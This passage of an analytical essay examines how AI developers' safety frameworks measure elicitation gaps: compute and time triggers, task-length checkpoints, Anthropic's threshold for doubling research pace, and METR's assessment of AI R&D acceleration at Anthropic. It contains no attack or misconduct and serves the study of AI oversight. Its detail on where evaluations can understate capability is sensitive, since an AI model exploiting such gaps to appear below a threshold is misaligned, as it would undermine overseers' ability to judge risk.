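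Under the second version, elicitation had to match what realistic attackers could do, and staff informally forecast further improvements. In the May 2025 text, Anthropic listed two conditions that triggered a new round of full testing. One was a 4x increase in effective compute, measured on automated tests in relevant domains. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no metric for their effect.

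Because one condition is measured in compute and the other in months, the two kinds of gain can't be combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has 3x the effective compute of the last one tested, and that five months of better elicitation are worth another 2x. Neither condition is met, even though the total gain is 6x if the two multiply. A company officer could still order a full assessment at their discretion.

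The same version includes a checkpoint worded in task length. To rule out its two AI research thresholds, Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks. A horizon multiplier suits this wording well, but the checkpoint doesn't give a success rate. On METR's original estimates, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached the bottom of the range at 50% success (2 hours 42 minutes) and needed a 3x longer horizon to reach the top. At 80% success (about 30 minutes), it needed 4x to reach the bottom and 16x to reach the top. (These comparisons are not METR's or Anthropic's.) Choosing the right unit therefore isn't enough if the threshold leaves out the success rate.

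### From a score to the pace of progress

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and argues from all the available evidence, instead of fixing the tests in advance. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains no numerical margin for elicitation.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

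A threshold defined as a doubling of the pace of progress is a multiple of a rate, while an elicitation gap is a difference in level. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold, for a total of 9x. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a total of 81x (9 × 9), not 18x. In this example, a one-time 6x gain equals about ten months of normal progress (ln 6/ln 9 = 0.82 years; not Anthropic's calculation). It would put a model about ten months ahead but would not speed up the following year's progress, unless the better model also sped up research.

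None of the four units measures that last effect. An evaluator would need to know how much a higher score raises researchers' output, and how much higher output speeds up progress. Neither link is simple:

- Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, along with standard economic modelling assumptions. Some of his colleagues disagree.
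- Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. An experiment that takes less time to write may still have to wait for computing power. The company clarified in April 2026 that its threshold concerns progress and not productivity, because readers could have taken the earlier wording either way.

Thresholds about biological weapons also concern a model's effect, in this case how much it helps a person with basic training. A trial with volunteers can measure that help more directly than the model's pass rate on laboratory questions can. The elicitation gap is then the difference between the volunteers' success rates with the model's ordinary setup and with a better one, in percentage points or log-odds. Evaluators must still infer from the trial how much the model would help in a real attack.

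### Other companies and the EU code

Like Anthropic, OpenAI words thresholds this way. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI tries to test for the full capability an attacker could extract, but it doesn't convert possible under-elicitation into a numerical margin.

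Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used units much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. One threshold in its 2025 framework concerns AI that makes AI development substantially faster than it has been historically. "Substantially" is even harder to convert into a score than Anthropic's "double".

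The EU's code of practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and to include a safety margin that allows for possible under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. The code doesn't set the margin's size or unit, so a developer could comply using points, log-odds, compute or task length. Regulators comparing two companies' margins might then have to convert between units themselves, without the scores or slopes they need.

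### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers, and used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main result, which is that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

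The estimate is close to the threshold, and the scale of the index can move it to either side. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on what METR assumes about the distribution of task difficulty. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before and by 19 points in the latest year. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio at 1.9. But if each point at the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement, the 19 new points might be worth only 11 of the old ones, and the ratio would be 1.1. (This example is invented.)

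An elicitation shortfall affects the measured pace only if it changes between models. If testers miss the same number of index points on every model, the shortfall cancels when they subtract one year's score from the next. In the example, if testers missed one more point on the newest model than on the model from a year earlier, the real rise would be 20 points and the ratio would reach the threshold of 2. A growing shortfall is realistic, since newer models gained more from larger token budgets on several kinds of task in AISI's studies.

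Other problems are unrelated to elicitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline matters because Anthropic's threshold also requires comparison with its fastest earlier period. The choice of metric matters too, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics it examined.

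Staff surveys don't settle the matter. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the survey behind it had a small sample and coarse questions.

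Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public wording of the verdict also did not show how close the result was to the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

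On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that the decision rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. These statements are compatible because the threshold includes progress that Anthropic expects. Better elicitation of one model could therefore no longer decide the company's position. An elicitation gap might still overturn the separate finding on Mythos 5.2, but only through an estimate of how much a better-elicited model would speed up research.

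### Matching the unit or reporting several

One view is that developers should always state the gap in the unit of the threshold. If the threshold is passing half of the tasks, they should report how many more tasks the model passes with better elicitation. This avoids converting between units with an uncertain slope and makes it harder for developers to pick the most flattering unit. It works well for thresholds worded as a score, and for thresholds worded as a task length if they include a success rate.

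The other view is that developers should report the gap in several units and disclose the conversions. Readers could then apply a different slope or compare the gap with results from other companies. The 2023 policy shows why this is useful, since nobody could check the one-in-ten rule against the 6x buffer without both a slope and a level of concern. But readers may treat four converted figures as four pieces of evidence. If all four come from the same two pass rates, a mistake in those rates makes them all wrong.

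When a threshold is a score, the case for matching its unit is stronger, and the developer can meet most of the other side's needs by publishing the pass rates, the number of attempts and the results for each task. For a compute buffer, the developer also needs to publish a scaling curve.

When a threshold is worded as an effect, the developer can't measure the elicitation gap in the threshold's unit, so it has to report the gap in the test's unit and defend the link to the effect separately. In an invented example, better elicitation raises a model's pass rate on research tasks from 30% to 38%. The developer might estimate that this would raise the pace of progress from 1.7x to 1.8x under one set of assumptions and to 2.1x under another. If both sets are plausible, the developer would need better evidence about how test scores relate to the pace of progress, not just a different unit for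 the 8-point gap, to defend a below-threshold verdict.
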